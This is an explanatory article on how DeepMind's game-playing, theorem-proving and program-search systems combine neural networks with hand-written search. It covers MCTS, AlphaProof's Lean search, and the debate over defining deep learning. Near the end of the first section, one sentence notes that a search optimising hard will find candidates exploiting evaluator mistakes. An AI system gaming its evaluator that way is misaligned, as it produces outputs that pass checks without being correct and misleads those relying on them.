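# Neural networks combined with explicit search: what AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve show about deep learning

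## The systems in question and why they are hard to classify

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are AI systems that DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built between 2015 and 2025. The first three play games, AlphaProof proves mathematical theorems, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write programs that solve problems in mathematics and engineering. All six combine a neural network, which learned its abilities through training, with a search procedure that programmers wrote. Researchers disagree about which part is more responsible for the systems' success, and this contributes to a larger disagreement about whether today's methods can lead to AI with general abilities.

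### The parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of connected simple units, and the weight on each connection sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network takes in numbers that describe a Go board or a sentence and produces numbers that represent a move, a word or an estimate. Deep learning is named after networks with many layers.

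Gradient training sets a neural network's weights by reducing a measure of error, called the loss, that programmers choose. The computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. AlphaZero's network, for example, estimates the result of a game from a given position, on a scale from −1 (defeat) to +1 (win). If the estimate *v* is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the outcome *z* is 1, and one term of the loss, (*z* − *v*)², is 0.64. The next adjustment then raises the estimate for similar positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran 700,000 such steps for each game AlphaZero learned, with 4,096 positions in each step.

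AlphaGo's training positions came first from records of games between human experts, then from self-play, in which the system plays against itself. AlphaZero used only self-play, starting from random moves. Self-play is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which the training signal is a reward that follows the system's own actions. AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve contain language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text and can therefore write proofs and code.

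In a system that plays games or proves theorems, a network can serve as a policy network, a value network, or both. A policy network assigns a probability to each possible next step. A value network estimates how well a position or a half-finished proof will turn out.

Explicit search is a programmer-written procedure that generates candidate moves, proof steps or programs, scores them and decides which to pursue. A search that tried everything would never finish. The tree of moves in Go, for example, contains about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature* in November 2025. The neural network narrows the options to explore. The game-playing systems use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one visit at a time and favours branches that look good or have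 been explored little. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use an evolutionary loop, which keeps a population of candidate programs, has a language model alter them, and retains those that score well.

A search also needs reliable information about its candidates, which can come from a simulator or a verifier. A simulator is a program that gives the exact result of any action, as the coded rules of Go do. A verifier decides whether a candidate answer is correct, and is called an evaluator if it returns a graded score. AlphaProof's verifier is Lean, a formal language and proof checker that checks every step of a proof. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement doesn't match the original problem (a misformalisation), a correct proof solves a different problem.

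Test-time compute is the computation a system spends on answering a question after training. AlphaZero had one minute per move in its matches, while AlphaProof and a companion program needed up to three days for some olympiad problems. A score therefore means little unless we know how much compute the system used. When a system makes repeated attempts, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of *k* independent attempts. For games they use the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 10 to 1.

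Finally, an ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system to measure what it contributed.

### The six systems

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the first AlphaGo paper, reported a 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which also searches without being given the rules. Its network learns a model of how a game responds to moves, and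 the tree search runs inside that model.

AlphaProof couples a language model to AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Google DeepMind entered it for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and described the outcome in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). For FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues put an evolutionary loop around an existing language model for code, without training it further. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), extends that approach from single functions to whole codebases.

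| System | What it learned | What people wrote by hand | What checks the answer | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Policy and value networks, from expert games and self-play | Tree search; rules of Go | Rules of Go | Beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaZero | One policy-and-value network per game, from self-play | Tree search; rules of each game | Rules of each game | Beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go |
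| MuZero | Policy, value and a model of the game | Tree search | Results from the real game, during training | Matched AlphaZero; set a record across 57 Atari video games |
| AlphaProof | Language model that proposes proof steps | Search over proof steps; contest problems in Lean | Lean | Solved three of six olympiad problems in 2024 |
| FunSearch | Language model for code, with no extra training | Evolutionary loop; evaluator; program skeleton | Evaluator | Found a record "cap set" (points with no three in line) in eight dimensions |
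| AlphaEvolve | Gemini language models | Evolutionary loop; evaluator; starting program | Evaluator | Multiplied 4×4 complex matrices in 48 steps, beating a 1969 method |

Between AlphaGo and MuZero, DeepMind removed two human-supplied parts, first the human games and then the rules used inside the search, but kept the tree search. Every system has an entry in the fourth column, though MuZero uses the real game only for the moves it plays, not when it searches ahead.

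### Two definitions of deep learning

Deep learning, defined narrowly, means one trained network that produces its output alone. A glossary on the fast.ai site, in *It used to be called big data* (2016), comes close to this definition when it equates deep learning with many-layered neural networks, one class of machine-learning algorithm among others. None of the six systems fits the narrow definition, because each combines a network with tree search or an evolutionary loop. All six fit a broader definition that covers any system whose main component is a trained network.

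Both usages appear in the literature, sometimes for the same program. Silver and colleagues concluded from AlphaGo Zero that "a pure reinforcement learning approach" was feasible in the hardest domains. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) described the same program and its siblings as "a deeply structured hybrid", because DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search and the system had not learned it. They disagree about the label, not the design. Google DeepMind's own labels are inconsistent too. Its olympiad announcement presents AlphaProof as a reinforcement-learning system and AlphaGeometry 2, the geometry program that competed alongside it, as a neuro-symbolic hybrid, meaning one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logical procedures. Yet both programs pair a language model with symbolic software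 that people wrote.

In December 2019 Gary Marcus debated the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they shared common ground on building hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the history of the methods. The organisers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists follow-up pieces by both men, including Bengio's definition of deep learning.

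The choice of definition can determine whether a claim about deep learning is true. One example is the claim that deep learning alone cannot beat the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues held a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. The Lee Sedol version rated 3,739 Elo, while AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its highest-probability move without search, rated 3,055. That 684-point gap implies that the network alone would win about 2 in every 100 games, so on the narrow definition the claim holds for this network. The same network with its tree search rated 5,185, so on the broad definition the claim is false.

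The "true" half needs qualifying. One network from 2017 cannot establish the limits of all networks, and the verdict depends on how strong the play must be, since the network without search was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The word "alone" is also ambiguous. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to imitate the moves selected by its own tree search, which were usually much stronger than the network's first guesses. Search therefore shaped how the network played even when it played without search, and the narrow definition does not settle whether such a network counts as working alone.

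The broad definition is also imprecise, because "main component" is vague. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat in 2017, relied at the time on an evaluation function that people had designed. Scientific American notes that it now pairs a neural network with its search tree. It's not obvious whether Stockfish is now a deep-learning system or a conventional search program with a learned part. Language-model agents are hard to classify for the same reason, because they usually run inside a harness, meaning the tools, context and control loop that programmers place around the model. Such an agent can still be an end-to-end learned agent, in which a trained network makes the choices and no hand-written search decides among them, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it is. In *From games to biology and beyond*, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) writes that Gemini's Deep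 Think mode reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", but this doesn't establish whether it used explicit search.

### Why the definition matters for forecasts

A common argument for doubting that dangerous general agents are near depends on how "deep learning" is defined. The argument is that deep learning alone cannot produce a general agent, and present methods are deep learning, so present methods will not produce one. The term must mean the same thing in both premises. On the narrow definition, the first premise may well be right, but the second is wrong, because the six systems are present methods and all of them add something to the network. On the broad definition, the second premise holds, but the first must then cover hybrids too, and evidence about the failings of bare networks does not show that hybrids cannot produce a general agent.

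Many sceptics doubt only what neural networks can do on their own. Scientific American reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, the vast majority said no, and most thought that a large dose of symbolic AI would be needed. Someone who holds this view could still expect general agents soon if they thought the missing part was easy to add. *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, an essay by Marcus, includes the same qualification, "alone", in its title. Hassabis expects that combining Gemini's models of the world with AlphaGo's search and planning and with specialised tools will be critical for artificial general intelligence. He and a critic who favours hybrid systems could agree about what neural networks lack on their own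 and still disagree completely about how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive.

The sceptic has a better reply, that hybrids have succeeded under special conditions. Whether it works depends on the evidence on several questions.

One difficulty in classifying these systems is telling how much of their skill comes from the network and how much from the search. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 Elo points without its search. Yet in a 100-game chess match in 2017, Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second to AlphaZero's 80 thousand and won none of the games. The network and the search depend on each other so heavily that removing one shows it was necessary, but not how to divide the credit between them.

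These systems also depend on a perfect checker. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that planning systems of this type needed the rules or an accurate simulator, which kept them out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. They developed MuZero to try to fix this. Romera-Paredes and colleagues restricted FunSearch to problems whose solutions are easy to evaluate even when they are hard to find, and Google DeepMind limits AlphaEvolve to problems where a program can verify the answer. The user typically has to write that program for AlphaEvolve, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It is unclear how much work this takes. Google DeepMind's team set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours, while *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints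 and rewards that would steer the system to valid solutions.

"Generality" can mean two things in claims about these systems. Algorithmic generality means that one training procedure works on many tasks, with a separate system trained for each. Single-agent generality means that one trained system handles many tasks. AlphaZero has algorithmic generality, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A forecast about general agents needs evidence of single-agent generality, or at least a reason to think that it will follow.

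The remaining question is whether these designs are safer than end-to-end learned agents. Some of their outputs can be inspected. A machine can recheck a Lean proof, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues read a program that FunSearch had found and simplified it by hand into an explicit construction. But the network that proposes candidates is as opaque as any other, and a search that pushes hard for a high score will also find candidates that exploit mistakes in the evaluator.

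## How game-playing systems combine a network with tree search

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero choose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds in total, and AlphaZero ran 800.

### One visit to the tree

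A visit has four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. Silver and colleagues' version for AlphaGo Zero is the easiest to follow because a single network makes all the estimates.

In the selection step, the program starts at the root and works its way down. At each position it takes the move with the largest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the probability that the network gave the move when the position first entered the tree. The number of earlier visits that took this move is *n*, and the number that took any move from the position is *N*. *Q* is the average value returned by those *n* visits. The programmers choose the constant *c*, which sets how much weight exploration gets.

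A move scores well if it has led to good results so far (high *Q*), or if the network rates it highly and the search has rarely tried it (high *P*, low *n*). Each visit to a move shrinks its exploration bonus, and visits to other moves slowly raise it again through √*N*, so the search eventually returns to moves it has neglected.

Selection ends when the program reaches a position that it has not yet examined. In the expansion step, it adds a branch for each legal move there, with *n* = 0 and *Q* = 0. The network runs once on the position and gives a probability *P* for each move and a value *v* for the position. The program uses *v* as the evaluation unless the game is over, when it uses the actual result instead. In the backup step, the program retraces its path to the root, adds 1 to *n* on every branch it took and includes the new value in each branch's average. The sign of the value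 flips at every level because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

Take a position with *c* = 1.5 and *N* = 36. Move A has *P* = 0.6, *n* = 30 and *Q* = 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 6/31, or about 0.67. Move B has *P* = 0.1, *n* = 5 and *Q* = 0.58, which gives 0.58 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 6/6 = 0.73. The next visit therefore goes to B, although the network gave A six times the probability. (This assumes that no other move scores higher. An unvisited move has a score of 9*P* here, so it would overtake B if its *P* were above about 0.08.)

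The search's next choice depends on the value of the new position. If that value is only 0.10 for the player choosing between A and B, B's average drops to 0.50 and its score to 0.63, and the search goes back to A. If the value is 0.70, B's average rises to 0.60 and the search stays with B. If the averages settle at 0.50 for A and 0.58 for B, and no other moves are considered, the rule will send about 290 of 800 visits to A and 510 to B.

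In a match, the program then plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest *Q*, because a move with two or three visits can have a high average by luck. Silver and colleagues give this reason in the first AlphaGo paper. If the search in the example stopped at 36 visits, the program would play A, even though B had the better average. After the move, the program keeps the still-relevant part of the tree and discards the rest.

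The constant *c* differs between programs. AlphaGo used 5. In MuZero it starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the search to produce their own training data. During self-play, the program runs a full search before every move and turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities, which the papers write as π. In the 800-visit example, π is about 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B.

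Self-play needs variety, or the program would play the same game over and over. For the first 30 moves of a game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random in proportion to π, and after that it takes the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so the search may try moves the network would otherwise rule out.

When the game ends, the rules give the result *z* (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The program stores every position of the game together with its π and with *z* from the point of view of the player to move. Gradient training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

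(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's value *v* towards the result of the game. The second, a sum over all moves *a*, pulls its move probabilities *p* towards the search's visit shares. In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and *k* is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). This term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training games.

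In the example, the network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.1, but the search's visit shares were 0.36 and 0.64, so the second term is 1.66 with natural logarithms. If training moved the network's probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, the term would fall to 0.77. The next time a similar position came up, B would start with a much higher *P*, so the search would reach B sooner and have more visits left to look further ahead. That search would produce a better target for the next round of training.

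AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three-day run. A longer run with a larger network played 29 million games in 40 days. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to run the searches that generated AlphaZero's games, and only 64 second-generation chips to train the network.

### Why search improves the policy

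Silver and colleagues describe tree search as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes the network's move probabilities and returns better ones. The network's probabilities come from one evaluation of the current position. The improved ones come from visit counts, the number of times the search tried each move, which also reflect hundreds of evaluations of later positions generated by applying the rules of the game. The network's initial probabilities may not account for a move that loses a piece three turns later, but its value estimate is much more likely to reflect the loss once the search reaches a position where the piece is gone.

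The loop is a version of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and using those estimates to find a better one. AlphaGo Zero uses the results of self-play games to evaluate the policy and tree search to improve it.

There is also a more formal account. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, a 2020 paper, proved that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the solution to an optimisation problem. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) states the problem as finding the policy π that maximises

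Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − (*c*/√*N*) · KL(*P* ‖ π)

The sum is the average value of a move chosen according to π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The best π therefore favours moves with high *Q* but is penalised for departing from the network's probabilities *P*. The penalty gets weaker as visits accumulate. With *c* = 1.5, its weight is 0.25 after 36 visits and about 0.05 after 800. The search therefore stays close to the network's probabilities at first and depends mostly on *Q* after many visits.

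At the solution, all moves have the same selection score. The selection rule brings the scores closer together because the program always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit reduces that move's bonus. After 800 visits in the example, both moves score about 0.59. A has an average of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.09, and B has an average of 0.58 and a bonus of 0.01.

Measured by *Q*, the solution is therefore at least as good as the network's own policy. The network's policy is one of the candidates and has no penalty, so a policy with a penalty can only be the solution if its average *Q* is higher. But *Q* is an average of the network's estimates. If those are badly wrong, the search can turn a good policy into a worse one, and the network will then learn the mistake in training. This kind of tree search converges to perfect play with unlimited visits, but 800 visits are far too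 few for that in chess or Go.

A conventional chess program backs up the value of the best line it can find, so one large error can reach the root. AlphaZero averages over all the positions it has searched below a move, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this lets many of the network's errors cancel out. The result *z* also keeps errors in check, because it comes from the rules rather than the network. If the network overrates a type of position, the program will keep playing into it and losing, and training on those losses will lower the value estimate. Early in training, when the network's estimates are almost meaningless, the results of finished games are the only reliable information in the loop.

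### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo relied far more on human input than its successors did. Its policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an online Go server, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. Silver and colleagues then trained a copy of this network further through self-play, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original when both played without search. But the search worked better with the original network's probabilities. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

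The stronger copy was still useful for training the value network. It played over 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned from one position per game. An earlier attempt used every position from the human games, but neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

AlphaGo also evaluated positions with rollouts. In a rollout, a much cruder policy played the game out to the end. This policy relied on small patterns of stones that people had designed, and it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo then averaged the rollout's result with the value network's estimate.

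Besides the positions of the stones, the networks received a set of features that DeepMind's programmers computed for every point on the board. These included the number of liberties (empty points next to a group of stones), the number of stones a move would capture, and whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the board.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the rollouts and nearly all of these features. Its input was the current board position, the previous seven positions and the colour of the player to move. It also merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs. Without the ladder feature, it had to discover ladders for itself and did so only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

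To find out what the human games had contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54% of professionals' moves, against 49% for AlphaGo Zero, but self-play made AlphaGo Zero the stronger player, and it was beating the second network within 24 hours of training.

Some of AlphaGo Zero's improvement came from two network design ideas that people devised, rather than from the removal of human knowledge. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games and used each with the same search. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition in which layers can pass their input straight through, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600.

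AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge of Go built in. Rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one, so the programmers trained the network on all eight versions of each position. They also matched the network's input to the 19×19 board and automatically tuned the search's constants for Go.

AlphaZero had to drop some of AlphaGo Zero's methods because they don't suit chess and shogi. Pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero can't rotate the board as AlphaGo Zero did. Chess has draws, so the network estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning. AlphaZero uses the same search constants for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of noise at the root, which depends on the typical number of legal moves. It also simplified training by continually updating a single network, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55%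 of 400 games against the current best one.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero was still given the complete rules, the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. Programmers also wrote an encoding of positions and moves for each game. In chess, the network's input includes castling rights and the number of moves without progress, and its output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, including illegal ones that the program discards. The details of the encoding seem to matter little. When the researchers replaced the structured list of moves with a flat one, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

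AlphaZero had very little built-in knowledge by the standards of computer chess. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that experts had refined the evaluation functions of the strongest chess programs over several decades. Stockfish, at the time, also had an opening book, tables of perfect endgame play and many hand-written rules about which lines to skip or extend. AlphaZero used none of these. Its tree search is hand-written, and a critic could call that built-in knowledge, but nothing in the selection rule refers to chess, so the search is much more general than what Stockfish's programmers built in.

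### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine what position follows from a move, which moves are legal, and whether the game is over. MuZero replaces the rules in all three roles with a learned model, which Schrittwieser and colleagues divide into three functions.

The representation function turns what the program observes, such as recent board positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a grid of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

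MuZero's program applies the representation function once to get the root. Each visit then has the same four steps as before. Selection uses nearly the same formula, but the program rescales *Q* to lie between 0 and 1 because video-game scores have no fixed range. To expand the tree, the program calls the dynamics function where AlphaZero would apply the rules. It then calls the prediction function to evaluate the new node, and the backup step adds in any predicted rewards along the path.

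The program trains all three functions together. It takes a stretch of recorded play, computes the hidden state at the start, and applies the dynamics function five times using the moves actually played. At each step, it compares its predictions with the reward that followed, the eventual result, and the visit shares from the search at that point. It then adjusts the weights of all three functions to reduce the errors. Because Atari games can last half an hour, for those the program replaces the eventual result with the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after.

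MuZero's hidden state only has to contain what the network needs to predict rewards, values and good moves. It doesn't have to look like the board. In a video game, predicting the colour of every pixel wouldn't help MuZero if most pixels had no effect on the score. The drawback is that people can't read a position directly from the hidden state, as they can in AlphaZero's tree.

MuZero's search checks which moves are legal only at the root, where the real game supplies the list. Deeper in the tree, the search doesn't rule out illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search also doesn't detect the end of a game and can continue past it. This does no harm because the network is trained to keep predicting the same value from there on.

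The table lists what people supplied to each program.

| Supplied by people | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made Go features and rollout patterns | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetries of the board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal moves at the root only |
| Encoding of positions and moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
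| Real game to learn from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows matter most to the wider argument. DeepMind's programmers wrote MuZero's tree search, including the selection rule, the backup step and the number of visits, while MuZero learned the model that the search uses.

MuZero still needed the real game during training, to show what each move led to and what reward it earned. Training took 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. Schrittwieser and colleagues also built a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that learns more from each recorded game by searching it again with the latest network. It needed only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, but its median score was roughly a third of the full version's. A game console can easily supply experience on that scale because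 the game runs faster than real time and losing a life does no harm.

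## How AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for proofs and programs

A Go board has only 361 places to put a stone, so AlphaZero's network can give a probability to every move. Because the next line of a proof or program could be almost anything, AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to suggest what to try and a separate program to check the suggestions.

### Proof states and tactics

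A proof in Lean is a sequence of tactics, which are elementary steps that change what remains to be proved. The proof state lists the open goals and the facts available for each. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean runs a proof one tactic at a time and accepts it if no goals are left at the end.

Suppose the goal is to show that *n*² + *n* is even for every natural number *n*. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two new ones, both of which must be proved. The first is that 0² + 0 is even, which Lean can settle by calculation. The second is that (*k* + 1)² + (*k* + 1) is even, given that *k*² + *k* is. Since (*k* + 1)² + (*k* + 1) equals (*k*² + *k*) + 2(*k* + 1), the sum of two even numbers, a few more tactics finish the proof.

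Some tactics are themselves small search programs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaProof, includes a two-tactic proof of an inequality from the 2020 olympiad. The first tactic applies a standard inequality between averages from Lean's library. The second, `nlinarith`, searches for a combination of known inequalities that implies the goal. AlphaProof gave it the cubes of four differences as hints. People wrote `nlinarith`, so part of AlphaProof's search happens inside hand-written tactics and never appears in its tree.

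### AlphaProof's network and training

AlphaProof's proof network takes a proof state as input, generates possible next tactics as text, and estimates how far the proof is from completion. It has 3 billion parameters, as Hubert and colleagues report in their paper's supplement, although some secondary accounts give the figure as 30 billion.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text). It then trained on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person had used there. The last stage, reinforcement learning, required far more problems than people had written in Lean.

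Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The model wrote many versions of each problem, for a total of 80 million formal statements according to Boulay, Moulin and Chai's slides, *Alphaproof and the IMO*. Some translations were wrong, but the blog post *alphaproof and the imo* points out that this did little harm in training, because AlphaProof only needed a large supply of statements to work on. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that may be provable or disprovable. During the main training run, AlphaProof tried to disprove statements in half of its attempts.

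In self-play, the difficulty adjusts automatically because the opponent improves along with the player. Proving a theorem involves no opponent, so AlphaProof uses a scheduler to adjust the difficulty. The scheduler allows 250 search simulations for the first attempt at a statement and 17% more after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000, which is reached after 27 failures. It gives statements that AlphaProof has fully proved a thousandth of the weight of those it classes as interesting, and it drops statements that AlphaProof has disproved. Each verified proof becomes training data for the network, as the results of AlphaZero's searches did.

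### A tree in which every subgoal must be proved

In AlphaProof's search tree, nodes are proof states and branches are tactics. The search repeats AlphaZero's cycle of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup, with some changes.

AlphaProof can't list every legal tactic, so it samples six from the network when it expands a node, and it can sample more at nodes it visits often. Boulay and colleagues report that AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the value of a state reflects how many more tactics the proof needs, and shorter proofs score higher.

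The largest change deals with tactics that split a goal into subgoals. *AlphaProof Paper*, reading notes on an account by Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, describes a "product node" for these cases. The search must prove every subgoal below a product node, and it passes back the value of the hardest one.

Suppose that induction leaves one goal that needs about 1 more tactic and another that needs about 12, while a rival tactic leaves a single goal that needs about 8. An average would put induction at −6.5, ahead of the rival's −8. AlphaProof puts it at −12, and the search favours the rival. Averaging would be misleading here because an easy first half is worth nothing if the second half can't be proved. (Games have a similar requirement, since a winning move has to work against every reply, but there the search handles it by looking for the opponent's best moves.)

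### Learning during the test

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it is given the problem. It generates variants of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and updates the network on the proofs it finds. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning and report that it can involve millions of variants of one problem. This produces a separate, specialised network for each of these problems.

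A variant of a problem might be a special case or a slightly weaker claim. AlphaProof may be able to prove some variants when it can't prove the original. This gives it successful proofs to learn from, which it can't get from a problem it always fails on, and what it learns can make the original easier to prove. Mathematicians also try variants when they get stuck.

The table gives the share of past olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation, measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

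| Computation per problem | Test-time reinforcement learning | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | No | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | No | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Yes | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Yes | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The third row uses 100 times as much computation as the second, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from trying for longer. AlphaProof's ability was also uneven. Even with 360,000 times the computation in the first row, it solved only a fifth of the combinatorics problems.

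### The 2024 olympiad

Students at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, people translated the problems into formal mathematical language before AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 began working on them.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of them was Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, 21 of them from AlphaProof. This was a silver-medal score, one point below gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Google DeepMind reports that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, so they were not held to the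 contest's time limit.

Four of the non-geometry problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Lean can check only a definite statement, so AlphaProof needed candidate answers to work on. In Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, a reader quotes the AlphaProof paper's account of this step. Gemini 1.5 Pro used Python to generate hundreds of candidates for each problem, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof then had to prove the right candidate and reject the others. It therefore had the correct answer to Problem 5 available but failed to find the proof.

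Problem 5 is to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid of hidden monsters. It requires almost no mathematical background, but *alphaproof and the imo* notes that the Google DeepMind team apparently took more than a day just to express it in Lean. People reason easily about a "strategy", but a Lean statement must explicitly define what the snail knows after each attempt and how it chooses the next one.

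AlphaProof's successful proofs were of different kinds. On Problem 2, it found the trick that the official solutions use, considering remainders after division by *ab* + 1. On Problem 6, it worked through a very long list of cases and apparently proved none of the general facts about the function that a human solver would establish first. The blog's author calls this solution a "complete grind". That seems fair, but it is still a considerable achievement, since nearly all of the contestants failed to solve the problem. Tree search ought to be good at long case analysis.

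AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a hand-written deduction engine. The engine uses fixed rules to derive facts about the diagram's angles, lengths and circles. If it can't complete the proof, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine tries again. In the 2024 problem, the model added a point *E* on one of the diagram's lines so that angle *AEB* was a right angle. This created pairs of similar triangles that the engine used to complete the proof, and the solution took 19 seconds. The model learned from artificial examples. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) had introduced this approach with the first AlphaGeometry. With ten times as much of this data and an engine a hundred times faster, AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, up from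 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

The 2024 result was the first medal-level performance by an AI system, and other systems soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists a gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that also uses MCTS. It also lists AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

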